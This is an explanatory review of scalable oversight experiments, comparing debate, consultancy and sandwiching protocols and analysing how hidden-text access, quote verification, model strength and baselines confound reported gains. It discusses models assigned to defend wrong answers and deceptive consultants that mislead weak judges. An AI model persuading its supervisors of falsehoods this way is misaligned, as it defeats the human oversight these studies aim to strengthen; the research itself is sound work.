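# Confounds from judge access, model strength and token budgets in scalable oversight experiments

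## What do these experiments compare, and how can a gain be misattributed?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than the person or model supervising it. The term also covers the methods proposed for this problem. Supervision here means the labels, ratings or critiques that developers use to train and check a system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that supervision keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance.

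Much current training depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever they rated highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) warns that when raters cannot tell true from false, such training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

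An oversight experiment is a small version of this problem. A weak judge, either a person or a smaller model, answers questions whose answers the experimenters already know. A more capable party helps the judge under a protocol, a set of rules that fixes who speaks, what each party sees and who decides. A protocol usually changes several things at once, so if the judge does better with it than without it, any of those changes could have raised the score, not just the protocol's central idea.

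### Debate, and a stand-in for the smarter debater

Much of this work goes back to debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents, each trying only to win, state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge can reach correct answers well beyond what they could have worked out alone.

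Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports but can follow each step without needing to hear every other argument about beaches and weather.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time can solve problems in the class P when working alone, and problems in NP when checking one agent's proposed solution. When judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. They offer this only as an analogy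 and leave it to experiment whether people and trained models behave anything like the players in the theorem.

Such an experiment needs debaters who outclass the judge, and in 2018 there were few tasks on which AI systems outclassed people. Irving and colleagues instead hid information from the judge, using a debater who "knows more" in place of one who "thinks better". Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a lying player, who both saw the whole image, each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. At least two differences contributed to that rise of almost 30 points. Players who could see the image chose the pixels, and they competed in doing so. An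 honest player choosing all six pixels alone would very likely have raised the score too.

### Sandwiching

Another way to create a gap between judge and helper is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, lay people try to get the best health advice they can from GPT-3, which had absorbed a great deal of medical text but would not reliably give the best advice it could. Clinicians then check how well they did. The overseer of a superhuman system would have no such graders, so it makes sense to test methods while graders still exist.

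Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified first trial in which participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. One task was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The other was reading comprehension with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. On the reading task, people alone scored 48.6%, the model at its best scored 66.9%, and people with the model scored 76.8%. The published score for readers with unlimited time was 93.5%. On MMLU, the corresponding figures were 57.2%, 65.6%, 75.4% and an estimated 90%.

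The trial was small, with four participants per task after Bowman and colleagues dropped one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the right answer after every question. Still, person and model together clearly beat either one alone. The model helped in different ways on the two tasks. On MMLU it supplied facts that participants did not know, while on the reading task participants used it to find relevant quotations in a story they had no time to read.

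### QuALITY and the hidden source

The reading task came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset created to test comprehension of long texts. All the early debate experiments described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used it. QuALITY has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Most of the texts are stories, mainly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library.

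The question writers read the whole text before writing their questions. To measure difficulty, Pang and colleagues then gave five other people 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text and answer. The questions that most of these people got wrong, about half of the total, make up the HARD subset. Readers with no time limit, voting in groups of three, reached 93.5% accuracy on the full dataset and 89.1% on HARD. So the questions have clear answers, but people often miss them in a quick search.

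This suits an oversight experiment because the experimenter can give the story to the debaters and withhold it from the judge. In this hidden-source setting, the judge sees only the passages the debaters quote. Michael and colleagues used the setting with human debaters, and they chose fiction because a judge can almost never guess from general knowledge what happens in an unfamiliar story. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so that guessing scores 50%. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes long-story reading comprehension as a proxy that researchers use because repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise.

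Unequal access to information is a narrow proxy for a stronger model's advantage over its supervisor. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They acknowledge that access to information is only one way in which a future model may be stronger than its supervisor. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap between model and supervisor should ideally come from differences in ability, such as mathematical or logical reasoning.

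### The protocols

Most later experiments use a narrower form of debate than the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to be free to choose their answers, and even to agree. Experimenters now usually assign two models to opposing answers, one right and one wrong. Each model receives the other's arguments, and a judge chooses between the answers.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. Whether this is a fair baseline is disputed. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) proposed this form as a better baseline in *Open consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison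 fits open consultancy best, since people don't normally tell a chatbot to defend a wrong answer.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added *double consultancy* in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two models defend opposing answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. This differs from debate only in that the models can't reply to each other. If the same models argue in both conditions, the difference in the judge's accuracy measures what refutation adds.

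Some experiments use a *critic* in place of a second advocate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which one model proposes and defends an answer, and the critic argues that the answer is right or wrong, according to its own assessment. Neither model has to defend a position it would reject.

Two reference conditions involve no helper. In *direct question answering*, the judge answers alone, which in a hidden-source experiment means without the text. A *source-access judge* answers with the full text available. Khan and colleagues call these the naive and expert judges, and Kenton and colleagues call them question answering without and with the article.

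### Reading a score

One way to summarise a result is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a lower and an upper reference score that a method closes:

PGR = (protocol score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR for weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Their lower reference is the weak model's score, and their upper reference is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. In a hidden-source debate, the natural references are the judge's scores without and with the text. A PGR of 1 means the method closes the whole gap, 0 means it closes none of it, and a negative value means the judge would have done better without the help.

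In an invented hidden-source experiment, the judge scores 55% alone, 60% with assigned consultancy, 75% with debate, and 90% with the source. The strong model scores 92% when it answers alone with the source. Debate's PGR is (75 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 20/35, or 57%. Consultancy's is 5/35, or 14%.

These percentages depend on the choice of references as well as on the protocol. With the strong model's 92% as the upper reference, debate's PGR is 54%. With consultancy's 60% as the lower reference and the source-access judge as the upper one, it is 50%. The choice of references can change the percentage much more in real data. In Bowman and colleagues' reading task, people using the model closed 63% of the gap between unaided people and untimed readers, but only 37% of the gap between the model's best solo score and the untimed readers.

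The point differences look simpler than a ratio, but most of them are mixtures as well:

| Comparison in the invented experiment | Gap in points | What differs between the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate over judge alone | 20 | Quotations from the source, a stronger model's reasoning, a case for each answer, rebuttal, more to read |
| Consultancy over judge alone | 5 | Quotations, a stronger model's reasoning, more to read, and a speaker who defends the wrong answer half the time |
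| Debate over consultancy | 15 | A second speaker, a guaranteed case for the right answer, rebuttal, quotations from both sides, possibly more to read |
| Judge with source over judge alone | 35 | The text |
| Judge with source over debate | 15 | The whole text instead of selected quotations, and no arguments, whether helpful or misleading |
| Judge with source over consultancy | 30 | The whole text instead of one side's quotations, and no one-sided advocacy |
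| Strong model over judge with source | 2 | Ability to answer from the same text |
| Strong model over judge alone | 37 | The text, and ability |
| Strong model over debate | 17 | The whole text and greater ability, against a weaker judge's verdict on a transcript |
| Strong model over consultancy | 32 | The same, where the transcript contains only one side |

Only two of the ten gaps have a single main cause. Giving the judge the text removes 35 of the 37 points that separate it from the "strong" model in this experiment. That model is barely stronger than the judge, and almost all of its advantage comes from having read the story.

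The five scores don't show how much of the 20-point gain came from adversarial argument, because the judge also saw quotations. Suppose the experimenters had deleted every argument from the same debates and shown the judge only the quotations. If the judge had scored 73%, the arguments added 2 points, but if the judge had scored 57%, they added 18. Debate's 15-point lead over consultancy doesn't settle the question either, because in half of the consultancies nobody argued for the right answer, and the consultant had an incentive not to quote the passage that supports it.

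### When is another cause a confound?

Several things besides the exchange of arguments can produce a gain or make it look larger than it is. Quotations may give the judge text that the design was supposed to withhold. A consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time may lower the baseline. The helper may be a stronger model whose reasoning would improve the judge's answers under any rules. The transcript may be longer, or the experimenters may have generated many candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive. The judge may already know some of the answers. A gain that appears when models are only prompted to debate may not hold once they are trained to win. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model may have already seen the task or its answers in pretraining.

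Whether one of these counts as a confound depends on what the experimenters want to claim. Surfacing evidence, for example, was part of the debate proposal from the beginning. Irving and colleagues allowed for questions involving far too much material to show a judge, such as a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet, and had the agents reveal small pieces of it. If two competing debaters find better passages than a lone consultant does, debate has done something useful, and the experimenters have learned that it surfaces better evidence.

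It would be a mistake to claim more than that, for instance that the judge has become better at telling sound reasoning from unsound. If it had, we would also expect gains on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' coding and logic tasks, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a critic has no passage to retrieve and can only help the judge check what is already there. If the 20-point gain in the invented experiment came from quotations, it gives no reason to expect a gain on such tasks.

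A stronger helper raises the same issue. Scalable oversight is meant to let a judge borrow ability from a more capable model, so a judge's improvement is real even if it comes from the helper's strength. That strength becomes a confound when experimenters compare a debate between strong models with a consultancy that uses a weaker one and credit the difference to the rules of debate.

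## How much of the gain comes from showing the judge hidden text?

When a story is hidden from the judge, anyone who has read it is an expert by comparison. The debater doesn't have to reason better than the judge, and in some experiments both are copies of one model. This kind of expertise is also unusually easy to pass on, because a judge who receives the right paragraph knows what the expert knows about that question, whatever the rules of the exchange.

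A short calculation shows how far quotations could carry a judge on their own. Suppose that a judge with nothing to read answers correctly with probability b, and that a fraction q of transcripts contain a passage that settles the question. If the judge recognises the passage when it appears, and does no better or worse than before when it doesn't, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) × b

A judge who guesses when unaided (b = 50%) and sees a decisive passage in half of the transcripts will score 75%, assuming the judge still guesses on the other half. Debate would beat the unaided judge under these assumptions, but so would consultancy or a decent search tool. The assumption about the other transcripts is the weakest, because they may contain misleading passages, which can leave the judge worse off than seeing nothing.

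### Judges who could search the story

In the first tests of debate on QuALITY, a dataset of hard questions about long stories, judges had access to the story, and debate didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets of the story. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the full text and could click on a snippet to go to its place in the story.

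The workers judged under three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets from both sides, or the story with snippets and arguments. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The snippets helped, even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

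The writers in that experiment never answered each other, which might explain the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having ten professional writers add counterarguments. It also used better judges, the 16 most accurate of 32 candidates, who had up to five minutes per judgment with the story. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counterarguments. They answered the rest wrongly or abstained. The differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance.

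Both experiments tested debate more strictly than most later ones, because their baseline judge already had the best passages from each side and only the arguments could produce a gain. But the arguments were short, and the pay encouraged deception. In the first experiment, writers earned 50 cents for each judge they won over to a wrong answer and 10 cents for each they won over to a right one. Parrish and colleagues saw the first result as weak evidence against debate in general.

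### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan and colleagues no longer showed the judge the story, and they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, which was also their strongest judge. The debaters read science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of the unhurried readers but fewer than half of the hurried ones had answered correctly. As in the earlier experiments, each question had two options.

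A debater could invent events in a story that the judge can't read. Khan and colleagues therefore used software to check each quotation against the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and mark it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. This design follows Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), which describes earlier debate experiments with Claude 2. Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much debaters could quote. They never tried to quote the whole passage, which would have given the judge the source, but Radhakrishnan would have penalized them if they had.

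Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds under the same overall word limit. For each argument, Khan and colleagues generated 16 candidates and kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. In the main human test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| Judge | Alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
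| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89%, from other readers |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge. The source-access judge is the same model as the model judge but can read the story, and that access alone raised accuracy by 44.5 points. Debate achieved 63% of that gain and consultancy 13%. Even when two experts debated with carefully selected arguments, the model judge scored more than 16 points lower than it did when it could read the story.

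The human figures are less firm. The 60% baseline comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the missing transcript isn't the only difference between it and the debate score. Khan and colleagues also didn't test people who had the story, so the 89% is the accuracy of QuALITY's own untimed readers on the wider HARD subset. Against that reference, debate closes 97% of the gap. But the questions used in the debates had passed a stricter filter, and Khan and colleagues expect people with the text to score above 89% on them. If such readers got everything right, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

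By the formula above, a decisive passage would have to turn up in 54% of debates to lift the model judge from 48% to 76%, and in 70% to lift people from 60% to 88%. If consultants defending the wrong answer always left the decisive passage out, q could never exceed one half in consultancy, and people could score at most 80%. They scored 78%. The model judge scored far below its own limit of 74%, presumably because the consultants misled it. Quotations could therefore account for debate's lead over the unaided judge and for part of its lead over consultancy, though this arithmetic doesn't prove that they do.

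Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, showing it only verified quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments, since an expert defending the wrong answer could then lie freely. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy under both protocols, because free text gave the expert defending the wrong answer more room to persuade. This goes further than the results of Parrish and colleagues, in which arguments made no clear difference.

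Kenton and colleagues read this as a sign that quote verification, rather than argument, contributes most to accuracy on QuALITY. They doubt that a person supervising a superhuman system would have a comparable tool.

The quotations-only version was still a contest, because two opponents chose the passages and each could answer the other's choice with a better one. The test didn't include quotations picked by someone with no side to defend, so it can't show whether competition finds better evidence than an ordinary search would.

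The human judges also relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the trial phase, 81% said they decided mostly on the basis of quotations. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong verdict in the main test, and in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts they blamed poor quotations from the debater defending the right answer. In 26%, they also or instead blamed that debater's failure to respond adequately to the opponent, so rebuttals probably had some effect on human judges. In consultancy, 74% of the errors involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

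Khan and colleagues chose to hide the story from the judge partly because debate worked in that setting. They had first tried debate with nothing hidden. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks, debate scored lower on nine of them than the best method in which a single model answered without debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 debaters, which were more capable than the judge, and again found no improvement on questions such as those in MMLU. They attribute this to the judge's knowledge: a judge that knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript, while one that can't see the story has to rely on what the debaters say.

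### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge saw only in verified extracts. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) in which the debaters read an expert's explanation of the right answer.

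In the other six tasks, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five used only text: the original GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, grade-school mathematics and formal logic puzzles. The sixth, MMMU, combined text with images. GPQA appears in both groups, so the same questions can be used with and without a hidden text.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant throughout the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table compares each judge's accuracy on the text-only tasks after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

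| Judge | Hidden article | Same material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but it never beat giving the judge the article. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, got more from reading the article than from having a much stronger model select and explain extracts.

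The results for Gemini Pro 1.5 best isolate the effect of the text, because when this model judges copies of itself, the debaters' only advantage is access to the article. Debate improved the judge's accuracy when the article was hidden, but made it less accurate than answering alone when nothing was hidden. On the image task, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

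Kenton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about oversight from that case, since a model judging its equal is not a weak supervisor. They also think Gemma 7B was too weak to use a debate at all. That leaves GPT-3.5, which showed a small gain, and Gemini Pro 1.0, which showed no clear gain, as the informative judges. The p-value of 0.037 for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, given how many comparisons the experiment included.

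Debate did beat assigned consultancy on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden. Kenton and colleagues concede that this is probably a weak baseline.

The gains may also be small because judges fail to use correct refutations in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. A judge needs much less reasoning ability to use a verified quotation from a story than to assess a disputed step in a proof.

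### Limited checking, and mathematics

Access to a source can also be partial. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented continents, and two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about them. The judge, either the same 70B model or an 8B model, never saw the descriptions. It could ask an "oracle", another model that had the description, whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle answered yes, no or not addressed. The table gives the share of 318 debates that the dishonest debater won.

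| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

A little checking made both judges worse. Of the verdicts that the 70B judge got right without questions but wrong with them, about 60% involved the oracle rejecting an honest claim that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, yet the oracle answered no. In about 80% of its reversals, the 8B judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

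With 20 questions, the 70B judge made no errors in 39 debates. This is weak evidence that the questions reduced errors, because at the judge's error rate without questions we would expect fewer than one error in 39 debates.

The 1.9% error rate is more surprising. A judge with no text and no verified quotations was right 98% of the time, which seems to contradict how poorly arguments alone did in Khan and colleagues' test. The type of question may explain this. The questions asked for overall assessments, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an economy, and in a sample debate the dishonest side accepted its opponent's main facts and disputed their significance. When a debater concedes the facts, the judge learns much of what is in the hidden text. There was also no score for a judge who saw only the question and the two answers, so the debates may have helped less than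 the 98% suggests.

In math problems, no text is hidden from the judge. Another experiment used 100 grade-school problems, setting generated wrong answers, with proofs, against the right ones. Four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, read single-turn debates between models drawn from a pool of seven. The judges did only slightly better with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently better than when they answered alone. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' results on tasks with nothing hidden. However, it is a limited test of debate because neither side can reply to the other's proof in a single turn.

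### Are the judges at fault?

Kenton and colleagues defend debate on the grounds that models are less used to reading two opposed arguments and picking the sounder one than to answering questions directly. Developers fine-tune models for direct question answering and choose their fine-tuning methods with benchmarks that test it. If they are right, the comparison with direct question answering favours the baseline, and a judge with some training in judging debates might do better.

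This explanation is plausible and fits the logic debates well. It also fits the difference between the two groups of tasks, since a judge could be equally clumsy with debates in both and still gain from them wherever they supply missing text. But to support it, a test would have to show that training the judge produces a gain when no text is hidden. Khan and colleagues improved GPT-3.5 as a judge by fine-tuning it on 569 examples from human debates, but the stories were hidden from the judge, so it may just have become better at using quotations.

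Results from newer models give some support to the idea that the judges were the problem. Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their coding and logic tasks. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which counts right and wrong answers equally. Adding a critic raised it by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. So a gain doesn't require hidden text, and the null results from 2024 shouldn't be generalized to all debate.

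There are also reasons to study the hidden-source setting. Radhakrishnan thinks that differences in ability are probably more relevant to future oversight, but that differences in information may have similar dynamics and are easier to study with current models. Unequal access is a real problem too, since a supervisor may not have time to read everything a model has read.

The experiments resemble that situation only where there is a trusted text to quote from. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may also have knowledge from training that they can't easily cite and no tool can easily verify. A judge facing such a model would be closer to the arguments-only condition, in which GPT-4-Turbo did worst.

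## Is a consultant who must argue the wrong answer half the time a fair baseline?

Debate beats assigned consultancy more reliably than it beats a judge working alone. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 22 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues found debate ahead even on text tasks where the judge could see everything. Debate may lead because the second speaker helps the judge, or because the lone consultant, who has to defend a falsehood half the time, misleads the judge so badly that any alternative would look good by comparison.

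### The first consultancies

The baseline comes from an experiment with human experts by Michael and colleagues, in which 19 people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, excluding those that readers had marked as answerable from a sentence or two, so a single quotation would seldom be enough to answer one.

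The judge, who never saw the story, began by giving a probability for each of the two answers. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, demand evidence or end the debate. Judges scored points based on the final probability they gave the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round, because debaters with enough rounds could quote the entire story. Consultancy followed the same rules with one expert, who had twice the space per turn to match the length of a debate round.

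| Experts | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

All four conditions used human judges. The 10-point lead with human experts is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference.

Judges did well in GPT-4's consultancies because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, against 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because a clumsy lie is easy to detect, while an honest consultant has no equally decisive way to prove its honesty. More skilled speakers therefore raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Michael and colleagues find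 this encouraging, since future models will argue better than GPT-4 did. It also means the size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how well the consultant deceives.

Human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%. But in 52% of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

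Michael and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time for two reasons. First, they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer produces the convincing falsehoods that such training might encourage. Second, a debate always contains one right and one wrong answer, so the judge has no grounds for favouring either side before reading. A consultant who is right half the time gives the judge the same starting point, so judge accuracy in debate and consultancy can be compared directly.

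Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the pool of participants changed in between, which weakens the comparison. They acknowledge that they didn't control data collection perfectly across conditions. When they fitted a statistical model that allows some judges to be better than others, the difference between human debate and human consultancy was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

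That model adjusts for who judged but not for practice. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of experience with debates but were still learning how to handle consultancies. In those sessions they worked out useful tactics, such as asking a consultant to extend a quotation or to respond to the best case for the other answer. Judges who had known these tactics from the start might have scored above 74%. But consultants were learning too, for instance that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other side, so it isn't clear which way the late start shifted the result.

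### What deference scores

The effect of the 50/50 assignment is easiest to see in a formula. Let a be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer, h the judge's accuracy on those questions, and w the judge's accuracy on the others. Then

accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × w

A judge who always believes the consultant has h = 100% and w = 0, so the judge's accuracy equals a. This is 50% in assigned consultancy, however much the consultant knows, and equals the consultant's accuracy in open consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the consultant's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. Such a judge would therefore score 21 to 38 points higher when the consultant chooses its side than when the side is assigned.

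The formula also shows that debate's lead in Michael and colleagues' experiment depends on how often consultants argue for the wrong answer. Their judges had w = 60%, and an overall accuracy of 74% implies that h was about 88%, if right and wrong assignments were equally common. If the same consultants had chosen their own answers after reading the story, and had been right 92.5% of the time (the experimenters' estimate of the best possible score on these questions), the judges would have scored 86% with h and w unchanged, slightly more than with debate. Judges who always accepted the consultant's answer without asking questions would have scored 92.5%.

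This does not predict what would happen with a consultant who is usually right, because an honestly mistaken consultant argues differently from one told to lie, and judges who knew the consultant was usually right would have trusted it more. Still, a 10-point lead for debate can disappear without any change in how well the judge evaluates arguments.

Assigned consultancy particularly penalizes judges who tend to agree. Because the consultant argues the wrong answer on half of the questions, any agreement beyond 50% must be a mistake. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so it could not have been right on more than 78% of questions. They also point out that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment more than 90% of the time. This limited its accuracy to at most 60%, and its reported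 score was 54%. Debate has no such cap, because a judge can't agree with both debaters. Part of debate's 22-point lead therefore reflects the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant.

Whether this makes the baseline unfair depends on what it is meant to represent. Raters who train a chatbot may be just as agreeable. If so, debate removes a real weakness. But the 50/50 assignment is artificial, so the 54% figure doesn't estimate how well supervision works without debate.

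### Letting the consultant choose

In Roger's proposal for open consultancy, the consultant picks an answer and justifies it, the judge rates how convincing the justification is, and training rewards the consultant for high ratings. After training, the supervisor takes the consultant's choice as the answer. This is close to how developers already train models on human feedback.

Roger argues that a possibly deceptive model can be allowed to choose its side, because a model trained to be convincing will choose whichever side is easier to argue, whatever it would otherwise prefer. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, the model will choose the correct answer. Assigned consultancy beats chance only under the same condition. If both cases are equally convincing, however, a deceptive model could choose the wrong answer every time,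 whereas random assignment would still give the right answer half the time.

Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary widely between questions. If the average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation of those reactions, a judge comparing two opposing arguments will pick the true one only about 56% of the time. A consultant who knows the truth but can't predict the judge's reactions does best by always arguing for the true answer, since that side is more convincing on average. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before committing to an answer, whereas a speaker with an assigned side has little reason to start a calculation that may come out against that side.

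In 2024, Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. None of the experiments described below trains an open consultant, so they don't settle that forecast.

Khan objected that nothing guarantees the premise, because the judge is not an expert and a false case in consultancy may be just as convincing as a true one. For example, one could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to reject one. The example with noisy reactions assumes that an argument stays equally convincing when its rival appears next to it, but Khan replied that the purpose of debate is to change how convincing the arguments are. When the false case is more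 convincing, a deceptive open consultant will exploit it at every opportunity. Khan did accept open consultancy as the better baseline for AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from models that may be working against their overseers.

One of the researchers who had used the 50/50 design added that nobody intended it as a practical way to answer questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by trusting it without supervising it, which leaves little room to see whether one method of supervision gives the judge more information than another. On this view, the proper comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which the model also chooses which answer to defend. Roger granted that training on debate would bring the same benefit, and that assigned consultancy is useful for learning why debate succeeds or fails. But anyone asking how best to use an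 untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative available.

Assigned and open consultancy seem suited to different questions. Assigned consultancy measures how well a judge resists one-sided persuasion, and making the consultant argue the wrong answer half the time makes that measurement sensitive. A claim that people should adopt debate needs a comparison with what they would do otherwise, which is closer to open consultancy.

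### When the strong model is wrong

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison using arguments they had already generated. They recorded which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Their assigned consultancies covered both answers to every question, so they kept only those in which the model had defended its direct answer. In each debate, they labelled the debater defending that answer the protagonist.

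The relabelling doesn't change the debates, so the judge's overall accuracy should be the same in open debate as in assigned debate. Only consultancy changes, because it loses the half of its transcripts in which the model defended an answer it would not have given. Since the transcripts were reused, the judge also couldn't know which debater argued for the strong model's preferred answer, though a supervisor in real use often would.

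Debate lost its lead when compared with open consultancy. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The first published figures understated open consultancy's accuracy, and the researchers corrected them after Roger's questions led them to look for bugs.

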